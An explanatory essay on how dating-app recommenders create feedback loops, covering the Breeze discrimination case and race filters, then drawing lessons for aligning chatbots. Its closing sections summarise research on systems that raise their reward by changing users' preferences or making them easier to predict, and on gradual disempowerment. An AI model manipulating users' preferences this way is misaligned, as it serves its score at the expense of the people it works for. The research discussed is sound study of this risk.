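A platform can explore by deliberately showing some profiles that its software wouldn't have picked. Suppose it fills a fifth of a user's list at random, with equal numbers from each group. If her taste is fixed, the in-group's share levels off at about 59% instead of approaching 100%. If her taste moves, exploration only slows the loop, because she still sees more in-group than out-group profiles and her taste keeps drifting. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, adding a little randomness to accurate software sped up the drift, because it helped the software find the items whose appeal grew fastest. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift.

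Requiring both people to agree can strengthen the loop or stop it. Suppose the software learns from matches instead of likes, and in-group men return 22% of the user's likes while out-group men return 20%. Each retraining then multiplies the odds by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the in-group's share reaches 87% after ten rounds. That is almost the same as in the moving-taste example, though nobody's taste has changed. If the men's rates were swapped, the two differences would cancel out and the share would stay at half. Fabbri and colleagues found that the rule for accepting suggestions mattered much less than the network and the algorithm, but in their model only the follower had to agree.

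People who leave also change what the software learns. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users stayed only if the software predicted that they would like a certain item. Each person who left was replaced by a newcomer, who was more likely to come from whichever of two groups was larger at the time. The group that was less interested in the item began with 504 of the 1,000 users and had 89 after 10,000 steps. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same process as a balanced population drifting towards a lopsided but stable mix.

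When some users leave an app, the average preferences of those who remain can shift even if nobody's taste has changed. Suppose half of an app's users like 24% of in-group and 18% of out-group profiles, while the other half like 20% and 22%. The averages are 22% and 20%. If half of the second group leaves, the averages become 22.7% and 19.3%, close to the moving-taste example after five rounds. Some of those users may have left because they found a partner, so the platform can lose data about the people it matched successfully.

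Feedback can also correct errors. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the software at first underestimated one group's interest in an item. The error disappeared as the software gathered new, accurate data on what those users clicked.

### Correcting for exposure

A platform can also correct its training data to account for which profiles it chose to show. After ten rounds of the fixed-taste example, every 1,000 profiles shown include about 722 from the in-group, of which the user likes about 159, and about 278 from the out-group, of which the user likes about 56. Inverse propensity scoring divides each group's likes by the chance that the app shows a profile from that group. This gives 159/0.722, or about 220, for the in-group and 56/0.278, or about 200, for the out-group, which restores the original ratio of 1.1.

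The method works only if the app shows every kind of profile at least occasionally, which is another reason to explore. If only 1% of the profiles it showed her were out-group, she would see ten and like about two, and each like would count as 100. One more like would raise the estimate from 200 to 300.

Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno (2025), in *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching*, adapt the correction to platforms where both people must agree. Their software estimates the chance that the platform showed the two people in each pair to each other. To keep rare pairs from dominating the results, it divides by the sum of all the weights and caps each weight, at 50 in their tests. The cap can make estimates too low, and in the 1% example it would cut the estimate for the out-group from 200 to 100.

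Kawamura and colleagues' correction produced its largest gains on artificial data, where 76% of users appeared in at least one other person's top ten, compared with 50% under an ordinary reciprocal recommender. The share rose only from 42% to 45% on real data about scientific co-authors, and from 43% to 45% on data about which users of a review site trusted each other. Accuracy improved slightly on all three datasets. The researchers did not use dating data, and they tested the software's predictions on existing records, so the results don't show whether the correction slows a feedback loop over many retrainings.

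A profile's score can depend on which profiles appear beside it, as well as on how often the app shows it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) points out that an option can get an unfairly low score because it tends to appear beside popular ones. Modelling how people choose among options shown together can reduce this error. On the app that Rios and colleagues studied, other profiles shown on the same day had only a very small effect, so the error may matter less for dating than for shopping.

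Corrections such as inverse propensity scoring cannot undo a change in taste. If the user's like rates had moved to 25.5% and 16.5%, the method would estimate those new rates accurately, and the platform would keep ranking profiles to match the taste it had helped to create.

### What happens on live platforms

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and equations, so the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people would respond. Testing software on old records doesn't solve this problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that such tests can find a bias in the data but can't show how it grows once the software acts on it.

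There is evidence from live platforms for separate parts of the loop. CoupLink's trial in the Tokyo region showed that a new ranking can change how many likes women receive, and Tinder and Hinge say that past likes affect whom they show. The trial didn't test how these two effects interact over time. Sekiya and colleagues' model took the software's predictions as given and assumed they were accurate. The trial was also too short to show whether retraining on the new likes would have widened or narrowed the range of profiles men saw.

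A platform could test whether retraining its ranking on users' behaviour changes their tastes or only the profiles they see. It would randomly give some users a ranking that retrains every week and others a ranking frozen at its starting version, and show everyone the same small number of randomly chosen profiles. If the retrained ranking showed people a narrower mix but both groups responded alike to the random profiles, the feedback loop would be narrowing what people see without changing their tastes. If the groups also responded differently to the random profiles, users' tastes might have changed, or they might have changed their minds about who would like them back.

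## When a platform may steer its users

A platform can slow a feedback loop by adding random profiles or by correcting its data for how often each profile was shown, but the company first has to decide what kind of list it wants, because no order is neutral. If a thousand men compete for twenty places on a list, alphabetical order favours men whose names come early in the alphabet. Ordering by distance favours neighbours, who in a segregated city are mostly men of the user's own race. Random order gives every man the same chance, but users miss many of the matches that good predictions would have brought them.

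A company therefore can't avoid influencing whom its users meet, but that doesn't make every influence acceptable. Similarly, a teacher has to choose books for a class but may not take a bribe to choose particular ones.

### Three standards

A platform could serve its users' present preferences, as shown by their likes and settings. According to the New Statesman (2023), Hinge has said its algorithm's only goal is to help people have good dates by introducing them to people who meet their preferences. A platform could instead serve the preferences users would endorse on reflection. Someone who likes only very tall men may consider that preference silly and welcome help changing it. Or a platform could aim to be fair to the people whose profiles it ranks, since they can't match with anyone who never sees them.

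These aims conflict most sharply over race. Suppose a woman likes 24% of the men she sees from her own race and 12% of the men from other races, but wishes race mattered less to her. If the app follows her likes, it will show her mostly men of her own race. If it follows her wish, it will show her more men of other races. If it aims for fairness, it will show men of other races as often as anyone else, whatever she wants.

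The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that romantic biases reflect wider patterns of discrimination with a long history, in response to the argument that a racial preference is just a taste, like a taste in music. A group of people whom nobody recommends also loses a common way of finding a partner, which matters more than the sales a singer would lose.

### The Breeze judgment

The Dutch app Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so users can't get around the ranking by scrolling further. The app has no chat function. Two people who like each other go straight to arranging a date, and Breeze charges them for the match.

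*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) is the first detailed academic analysis of Breeze's legal case. Some users had told Breeze in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity. The company checked its app and concluded that the app was probably showing dark-skinned people less often than light-skinned people. Most users were light-skinned, Breeze believed that people often prefer their own ethnicity, and its software favoured profiles with a high predicted chance of a match.

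Breeze reported its suspicion to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent, state-funded body that issues advisory decisions on discrimination. It asked whether it could lawfully change its algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could go in raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match, since this might count as favouring them for their skin colour.

In September 2023 the Institute decided that users are free to choose dates by ethnicity, but that a company may not discriminate in providing a service. It found no direct discrimination, because Breeze's software had no data on ethnicity and no access to photos. It did find indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a certain ethnicity at a particular disadvantage. Breeze was therefore both allowed and required to change the algorithm. The correction would not be positive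 discrimination, because dark-skinned users would appear "only" as often as everyone else, according to the Institute's reasoning quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*.

The Institute had little evidence for its decision. It accepted Breeze's assumptions, and nobody presented a statistical test. It also did not decide whether Breeze had broken the law, because Breeze had not argued that the indirect discrimination was justified. Indirect discrimination is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think such a defence might have succeeded. Breeze could probably have shown that its software produced more matches than random suggestions, but it would have had more trouble showing that no workable alternative would do less harm to dark-skinned users.

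### What equal exposure would mean

The Institute said that Breeze is not allowed to amplify its users' preferences. Suppose users like 10% of the light-skinned profiles they see and 8% of the dark-skinned ones. The table shows what happens to an average profile in each group under three rules. The exposure figures in the last row are invented.

| How the app sets exposure | Times shown (light / dark) | Likes received (light / dark) |
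|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100 / 100 | 10 / 8 |
| In proportion to popularity | 100 / 80 | 10 / 6.4 |
| Strongly favouring popular profiles | 100 / 40 | 10 / 3.2 |

Even under equal exposure, dark-skinned users get 20% fewer likes, because users' preferences still affect whom they like. Showing users in proportion to their popularity widens the gap to 36%, because the same preferences then affect both who is shown and who is liked.

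Computer scientists call equal exposure across groups demographic parity. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider it a plausible reading of the decision, but point out that it may leave the average user with fewer matches and that groups can differ in exposure for harmless reasons. If members of one minority usually find a partner on their first date and leave, the app will show them less often without harming them. The app could compare only equally active users, but people may become less active because the app rarely shows them.

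Breeze also struggles to measure the problem, because European privacy law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity. Breeze could ask users for consent, but those who agreed might not resemble the rest. The EU's AI Act lets developers of "high-risk" systems use such data to correct bias, under strict conditions, but it doesn't list dating apps as high-risk.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze reduce popularity bias instead, which requires no data on ethnicity. A cap on exposure like CoupLink's might reduce that bias, although CoupLink's trial did not test whether the cap helped any ethnic group. Platforms can also change things other than their software. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have deterred some Muslims, and now also lets couples choose their own venue.

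According to *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a research summary by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), fairness measures can form part of a test for discrimination but can't by themselves prove or prevent it.

### What Breeze did next

A year after the decision, Breeze's matchmaking researcher described how the company had sought expert advice and tried to audit its system without violating privacy law (Crul, 2024, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*).

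Breeze updated its public explanation of the software on 18 November 2026. The software still ranks profiles by the chance of a match, and it shows new users mostly people whom other users like. Users can join communities, some of which relate to a nationality or ethnicity. To prevent bias, Breeze withholds each community's name and subject from the software. But the software counts how many communities two people share, and it uses how often the user has liked members of those communities. Breeze concedes that this can still reflect ethnic preferences.

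Breeze's software now also uses photos. It converts each profile's photos and text into a set of numbers and compares them with an average of the profiles the user has accepted. In 2023, the Institute found no direct discrimination partly because the algorithm didn't use photos. If the numbers capture skin colour, Breeze can no longer rely on that reason, and its ranking may follow racial preferences more closely. The company hasn't said whether dark-skinned users now appear as often as others.

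### The dispute over race filters

Breeze has no ethnicity filter. Grindr sold one to paying users until June 2020, when it announced that it would remove the filter in support of the Black Lives Matter movement, according to Monash Lens' *Grindr is deleting its 'ethnicity filter', but racism is still rife*. Grindr had already banned phrases such as "No Asians" from profiles but kept the filter. Match Group defended its own filters, which it offered on Hinge but not on Tinder. A spokesperson told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that minorities who "would otherwise not find each other" had often asked the company for filters.

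Some minority users make this argument. In Stylist's *Why race filters create a safer experience for Black women*, a woman who had found very few Black men on dating apps says Hinge's filter "revolutionised" her experience. A filter can make a much bigger difference to users from a small group. Suppose 80% of the people on an app are white and 5% are Black, and each user sees 20 profiles in random order. With a filter, a Black user who wants a Black partner would see 20 Black people instead of an average of one, while a white user who wants a white partner would see 20 white people instead of an average of 16.

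The same arithmetic also shows the harm of filtering by race. Black users would disappear from 80% of screens if every white user filtered for white partners, while white users would disappear from only 5% if every Black user filtered for Black partners.

Jessie Taft of Cornell Tech, whose team reviewed 25 popular dating apps in 2018, objects that a filter turns a class of people into "a hindrance to be filtered out". According to GCN, Taft told the Chicago Tribune that when most users want to dehumanise a small group, a platform should listen to that group rather than the majority. This is good advice, but members of the group may disagree with one another. Olivia, a mixed-race 21-year-old in Restless Network's *It's Not Preference, It's Prejudice*, dislikes filters because they help people who fetishise particular races.

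A platform could let users filter by race only to find members of their own group, and only if that group is small. This would preserve most of the benefit for minorities and prevent most of the harm. But the platform would have to record everyone's race and give people different tools based on it, which would be legally risky in Europe and offensive to many users elsewhere.

A ranking algorithm can still use race after a platform removes its race filter. According to an essay in Time, Match Group has filed patents suggesting that its algorithms select by ethnicity, although a patent doesn't prove that a company uses the method. In Boston University's *Online Dating Creates New Forms of Digital Racism*, the sociologist Celeste Curington doubts that a "color-blind" app would end racist treatment of its most marginalised users. She suggests letting people connect first over shared interests.

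A similar dispute arose in November 2026, when Grindr tested a filter for users on PrEP, a medicine that people without HIV take to prevent infection. Advocates quickly objected that the filter could become a way to exclude people who have HIV, as The Advocate's *People are calling Grindr’s 'On PrEP' filter test flagrantly exclusionary* (2026) reports.

Paternalism means restricting people for their own good. A company could be accused of it if it thinks users would be happier in mixed couples and so removes a race filter they want. Removing the filter to give Black users a fair chance of being seen is not paternalistic, because the company is acting for the sake of other people. Users can still reject anyone, but they lose time without the filter, and minority users who are looking for one another lose the most. The company should therefore check that the change helps the people it is meant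 to help.

### A simulated platform without a race filter

In *Debiasing Desire* (2018), Hutson, Taft, Barocas and Levy argue that platforms can reduce racial bias by changing their search tools and filters, their matching algorithms, and the rules and messages that tell users how to behave. The South China Morning Post article *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination* reports that some apps have kept the race filter but added other categories. Anderson and colleagues argued in 2014 that more opportunities to meet would not necessarily lead to more interracial relationships, because many people prefer partners of their own race.

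*An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph, 2021) simulates a dating site to explore this disagreement. Each artificial user, or agent, belongs to one of two races. The site begins with 300 agents and gains four a day for more than five years. Agents search, exchange messages and date until they leave as a couple or give up.

Each agent divides a total weight of 1 among the traits it cares about. For traits such as race and musical taste, a similarity counts in a person's favour and a difference counts against them. The agent then agrees to write to someone, or to stay with them, with a probability of

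*1 / (1 + e*<sup>*−(score + time)*</sup>*),*

where *time* is how long the two have been in their current stage of dating. Suppose an agent gives race a weight of 0.6 and music 0.4. Someone of another race with the same taste in music scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so at first the chance of a yes is 45%. If the weights were the other way round, the score would be 0.2 and the chance 55%.

Agents' preferences also change. An agent gives race more weight after a good experience with someone of the same race, and the norms of the site or the wider society can have the same effect. Ionescu and colleagues built these changes into the model, so it can't show whether real users' preferences change this way.

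At first, agents could filter by whichever trait mattered most to them, including race. The researchers then tried several of the changes Hutson and colleagues had proposed.

| Change to the site | Interracial share of long-term relationships |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| Remove the race filter but keep the others | 18.3% |
| Also show people who left the filtered trait blank | Up 3.4 points |
| Encourage users to give race no weight | Up about 4 points |
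| Increase the number of traits from five to nine | Up 2 to 3 points |

Removing the race filter had the largest effect, but it also reduced the total number of long-term relationships by almost 20%. For every 100 couples that would have formed with the filter, removing it led to about four more interracial couples and 24 fewer same-race couples. Most of the increase in the interracial share therefore came from the drop in same-race couples.

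The effects also depended on the society around the site. Removing the race filter achieved less when other traits were closely linked to race, because agents could filter by those traits instead. Encouraging users to ignore race worked better when norms strongly influenced preferences. Even then, society's norms influenced agents again once they began dating offline, which could undo some of the change.

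The simulation left out matching algorithms and showed search results in random order, so it did not test the effect of ranking. Its figures are much less reliable than its general finding that a platform can raise the share of mixed couples by making it harder for other couples to meet. Evidence from real marriages suggests that filters explain only part of the difference between platforms.

Ionescu and colleagues don't consider same-race relationships harmful in themselves, and note that members of an oppressed group may have good reasons to want them. They worry that widespread racial homogamy helps to maintain inequality. But a company that accepted the simulated trade-off would be leaving some people single for the sake of a more equal society, which demands much more of them than looking at a few more profiles.

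### Preferences about preferences

A company that sets out to change what users want needs a further justification. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that it has to know users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, might enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them because avoiding them rules out so many dishes.

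People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by trying new things but object if a company gives them the same taste without their permission. Ashton and Franklin call these wishes "preference-change preferences."

One argument starts from the fact that the same change can be welcome to one person and unwelcome to another. Knowing that a recommendation caused a change doesn't show whether the user welcomes it. Preventing every change a system might cause would also stop people from developing in ways they want, so the system has to find out what each user wants.

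Suppose Leila and Ruth both like 24% of men of their own race and 12% of other men. Leila wants to become more open, while Ruth wants a husband who shares her family's traditions and doesn't want that preference to change. Software that learns only from likes would treat them the same.

Each woman can expect to like 4.8 of the twenty men on her list if the app shows her only men of her own race, and 3.6 if half are men of other races. Leila might gladly accept this loss for three months. For her, the mixed list isn't paternalistic, because it serves an aim of her own. If the app gave Ruth the same list to try to change her taste, it would be acting against her wishes, even if its goal were admirable.

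Ashton and Franklin propose that a system predict how a recommendation will change a user's preferences and ask for the user's consent before showing it. They compare this with film ratings, which warn viewers about content before they watch. Dating companies can't yet make such predictions, because researchers have hardly studied lasting changes in what users want. An app could offer Leila a broader mix of men, but it couldn't honestly promise that she would come to like them. It could also show her what it has inferred about her taste and let her correct it.

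Consent also has limits, because a system could first change a user's meta-preferences and then claim permission to change their other preferences, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. For example, an app might keep telling Ruth that open-minded people have better relationships until she agrees to the mixed list. Her approval afterwards would not be enough either, since it might be a product of the change. The app should therefore ask in neutral words before it changes the list, and accept a refusal without asking again every week.

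Some kinds of influence, such as deception, are wrong whatever the user's meta-preferences (how they feel about their own tastes). OkCupid deceived badly matched pairs when it told them they were a 90% match. *Manipulative Matchmaking* (Taimur, 2025) argues that Tinder and Hinge condition users' behaviour through features such as game-like rewards and opaque algorithms, and examines how European law treats these designs. Knowing a user's meta-preferences matters most when an app is honest about what it shows and the only question is whether the user welcomes the effect.

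Ruth's wishes also don't settle what the app owes to the men it ranks. Suppose men of other races make up a fifth of those eligible for women like her and Leila. Equal exposure would give them an average of four places in each list of twenty. If 40% of the women chose Leila's list, which has ten such men on it, the average would be four even if the other women saw none. The men might still fairly object to being hidden from those women. If only 10% chose Leila's list, the other women would each have to see three or four of the men to keep that average. The app could then justify showing Ruth a few men she will probably decline, because they deserve a chance to be seen, but it would not be entitled to try to change her mind about them.

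## What the case shows about aligning AI to human preferences

A dating app learns what to show from its users' likes, and developers train chatbots on human judgements in a similar way. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, software that scores answers. The chatbot then answers new questions, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

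Developers usually fit the reward model to a rule such as

*chance of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + e*<sup>*−(score of A − score of B)*</sup>*).*

If raters pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time, A should score 1 point more than B. Each answer gets a single score, as if people would judge it the same way next year and talking to the chatbot had no effect on their judgement.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that developers stop collecting ratings at some point. The finished chatbot therefore reflects preferences as they were when the ratings were collected, while its users and the world keep changing. An assistant with a memory can keep updating its picture of each user, which makes it more like a dating app.

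### A reward that can change

The usual mathematical model of such training is a Markov decision process. It consists of the situations a system can be in, the actions it can take, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a fixed rule that sets the reward for each step.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows a person's reward function to change. Its model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, gives the person a "cognitive state" that covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state.

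In the main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows them to him, he will become a believer and want more. He values the first one at −100 and each later one at 100, judging each when he sees it. The total is positive from the third one onwards, so a system that adds up his reactions as they happen turns him into a conspiracy theorist. No course of action is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the believer.

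The numbers alone can't determine whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should count. If the system had offered him piano lessons that he hated at first and then loved, most people would favor his later preferences.

### Two types of partner

The same problem can arise on a dating app. Suppose a woman values a partner of type X at 10 and one of type Y at 6. The app shows her only type Y for a month, after which she values X at 4 and Y at 12, and she pairs with a Y.

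| | Partner X | Partner Y |
|---|---|---|
| By her initial preferences | 10 | 6 |
| By her final preferences | 4 | 12 |

In this example, whose numbers are invented, the steering left her 4 points worse off by her initial preferences, because she could have had an X, and 8 points better off by her final ones. A company that measured only her satisfaction at the time would see it rise from 10 to 12 and report a success. But the 10 is her rating of X under her initial preferences and the 12 is her rating of Y under her final ones, so the 12 isn't necessarily worth more than the 10.

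Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose when preferences can change. To apply them here, suppose the app shows her one type each month for six months, and her values change permanently after her first month of Y. Suppose also that without the app she would have met only Xs and kept her initial preferences.

| Objective | Which preferences count | Six-month score, X / Y | Main weakness |
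|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has each month | 60 / 66 | Can reward changing her |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | 60 / 72 | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | 60 / 36 | Can lock her into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the app | 60 / 36 | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has each month, but the app may not alter them | 60 / not allowed | May leave the app with little to do |
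| Myopic reward | Those she has now, with no thought for later months | 10 / 6 in the first month | Cannot plan, and can still influence her |
| Privileged reward | A set that somebody declares correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them: each must rate the result at least as highly as having no app | Y fails, with 36 against 60 by her initial preferences | Often permits only inaction |

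Only the real-time and final objectives clearly favour steering her towards Y. The others look safer mainly because the example gives no reason to doubt her original preferences. If X meant men over six feet tall and she thought her own height rule was silly, most of them would favour keeping the rule against her wishes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a person's wishes about how their preferences should change.

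Serving someone's initial preferences can even push them away from those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward persuades him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

The result also depends on how far ahead the software plans. Under the real-time objective, showing the woman Ys for three months scores 6 + 12 + 12 = 30, the same as three months of Xs. Over four months or more, Ys score higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases where only one change is possible and it can't be reversed. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, changing them is the best policy for any system that plans far enough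 ahead.

A system that plans less far ahead isn't always safer. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, so only a system that optimizes for longer-term results is rewarded for avoiding it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning horizons.

They argue that recommendation software trained to maximise clicks over time comes closest to the real-time objective. RLHF resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them. It also resembles the myopic objective, since training often considers one answer at a time. Published dating rankings are mostly myopic too. CoupLink's software plans for one day and Rios and colleagues' software for two, so a change in taste that takes months would add little to what either is built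 to maximise.

### Earlier work on hidden incentives

Software can still exploit long-term effects that its designers meant it to ignore. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a recommender judged on its predictions can improve either by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict, which it can do by changing their interests or driving some of them away.

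One experiment tested when software takes the unwanted route, using a game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting gains the learner half a point now but loses it a whole point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should therefore always defect.

Simple learners almost always maximized their points in the current round. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, many learners cooperated, giving up points in the current round to gain more later, even though the reward was the same. Q-learning, another standard method, produced this unwanted behavior in three of five runs without any such selection.

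Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article always increased interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of people who kept using the service change faster and further. Rotating the learners among different environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well for the recommender.

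A dating company might reproduce this selection by hand if it ran ten versions of its ranking for several months, dropped the worst and copied the best. Even if each version predicted only the next like, the company could end up choosing the one whose users had become easiest to please.

Two years later, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking for such changes before releasing a new recommender. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to predict how users' preferences would develop under the new recommender. It scores the recommender by three sets of preferences: those users would have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

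If the three terms are weighted equally and random profiles would not have changed the woman's taste, steering her to Y scores 12 + 6 + 6 = 24, and leaving her with X scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. The two added terms put X ahead, although Y would score higher on current satisfaction alone, 12 to 10.

The researchers tested the approach on simulated users. These are the average total scores when the software could learn from the simulated users directly:

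| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best on the usual measure and worst on the other two. Adding the two terms lowered its score on current preferences by 30%. The results were similar when the software trained on a model of users learned from past records, which is all a real company would have.

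But the researchers designed the simulated users so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them, and their method has to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. Random recommendations are also an imperfect substitute for having no recommender, because on a dating app they would show a user the local mix of people, which could also affect the user's taste.

### Two proposals from 2026

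Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form many of their preferences while interacting with others and with technology, so software can't simply discover them. They distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and general values. A man using a dating app might want to keep swiping, hope to get a date for Friday, think of himself as a loyal partner, and value family above all. His likes on the app mostly record his momentary wants.

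Kanwal and Tran would let a system try to improve a person's well-being only within five limits:

- It should not set a person's wants, goals and values against one another.
- The person should approve of how things went when looking back.
- It should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
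- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

OkCupid's false compatibility scores would break the fourth limit. The woman's move from X to Y would pass the second limit, because she now values Y at 12 and X at 4, but the third could stop it. One way to measure the distance between her old and new preferences is to add the changes in value, 6 for X and 6 for Y, which gives 12.

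The third limit combines a budget for the total distance, added up over time, with a cap on the distance at any one moment. A shift of 2 points that lasts six months uses 12 points of the budget, as does a shift of 12 points that disappears after one month. The cap could rule out the larger shift even if the budget allowed it.

How strict this is depends on the baseline the system is compared with. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be a fairer baseline for teaching software than no teaching. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when existing preferences reflect discrimination, which is the problem with race on dating apps. They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often, but their own proposal leaves others to choose the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline.

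Their most useful distinction for dating is between what an algorithm selects and how designers present it. Hearts on profiles and a change in displayed age both affected whom people approached, and an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed these effects. Neither experiment, however, set out to test a ranking.

Tomašev and colleagues study the opposite danger, an assistant that keeps people as they were. Their model tracks a user's values, the assistant's picture of those values, and the values that would best suit current conditions. Leaving out the influence of other people, the rules are

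*change in user's values = α × (assistant's picture − user's values) + w × (best-suited values − user's values)*

*change in assistant's picture = λ × (user's values − assistant's picture).*

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *w* is how quickly the user adapts, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the assistant's picture always trails the user by *v*/*λ*, and so keeps pulling the user back. The user ends up behind the best-suited values by

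*v × (α + λ) / (λ × w).*

With the study's default settings of *v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.1, the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no pull, 0.08 at the default pull of 0.1, and 0.24 at a pull of 0.5. If the pull stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls from 0.08 to 0.048.

*α* measures how strongly the assistant pulls people towards an outdated picture of themselves. Tomašev and colleagues call this "alignment strength", a term they acknowledge is unusual. Their conclusion that stronger alignment leaves users worse off when conditions change is therefore less paradoxical than it sounds.

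Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users, each with an assistant. After a sudden change in conditions, users whose assistants pulled strongly on them took longer to adapt. These users kept using their assistants because use in the model depends on whether the assistant and user agree, not on whether either has adapted to the new conditions. The researchers call this a "trust trap".

The trap could also slow down institutions. In the model, if institutions adjust to people's current values as quickly as people adapt to their conditions, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, or a third if assistants have the default pull.

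A dating app could hold someone back in the same way. If a woman liked lawyers in January but prefers teachers by June, an app that updates slowly will keep showing her lawyers. Faster updating would help her, but it would also speed up any feedback loop. The model leaves out the feedback effect because its assistants don't choose what users see.

It also assumes that adapting to current conditions is good for people. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a helpful change from the erosion of human rights. If a society became more hostile to interracial couples, an assistant that preserved its users' older, more tolerant preferences might benefit them.

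### Slow change that nobody plans

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for worrying about gradual influence. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, staff armies and pass on ideas. If AI takes over those roles, the systems will no longer need people, and people's votes and purchases may also count for less. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

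Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. In the past, a set of beliefs that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such beliefs in circulation with less need for human followers. They could also offer patience and affection that other people give only in limited amounts. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI romantic partners are becoming more common.

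This can happen without any system intending harm. Each person who spends an evening with an AI partner instead of going on a date may get exactly what they want that evening. But if millions do so, those who still want a human partner have fewer people to meet, even though every individual measure of satisfaction could be rising.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people would fail to stop the change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that major technologies usually provoke. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would coordinate against the change. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and that giving the state more power to protect people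 could create a new danger.

The history of dating apps fits Jedlička's view better so far. Users' complaints led Breeze to question its own algorithm, and Grindr removed its ethnicity filter. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will no longer be needed, and that hasn't happened at dating companies. They still need people on both sides of every match, while a company that sells AI partners needs only the customer.

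### How far the analogy holds

The main lesson from dating apps is that high scores on measured preferences don't show that a system serves people. Some differences between dating apps and chatbots make this lesson more important for chatbots, and others make it less important.

Dating requires two people's consent, which limits what an app can gain from changing one person's taste. Suppose 40% of X men would like the woman back but only 10% of Y men would. Showing her an X is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, while showing her a Y is worth only 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 even after her taste has changed, so the app would gain nothing by steering her toward Y men. The concern is greater with a chatbot, because it can itself supply whatever it has encouraged a user to want, such as praise, company or a certain kind of story, without a second person's consent.

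A dating app loses the users it serves best when they find a partner, while a good chatbot can keep a satisfied user for years. A chatbot company therefore has less incentive to withhold a good result, so this part of the dating case applies poorly to chatbots. But longer use also gives a chatbot more time to influence someone.

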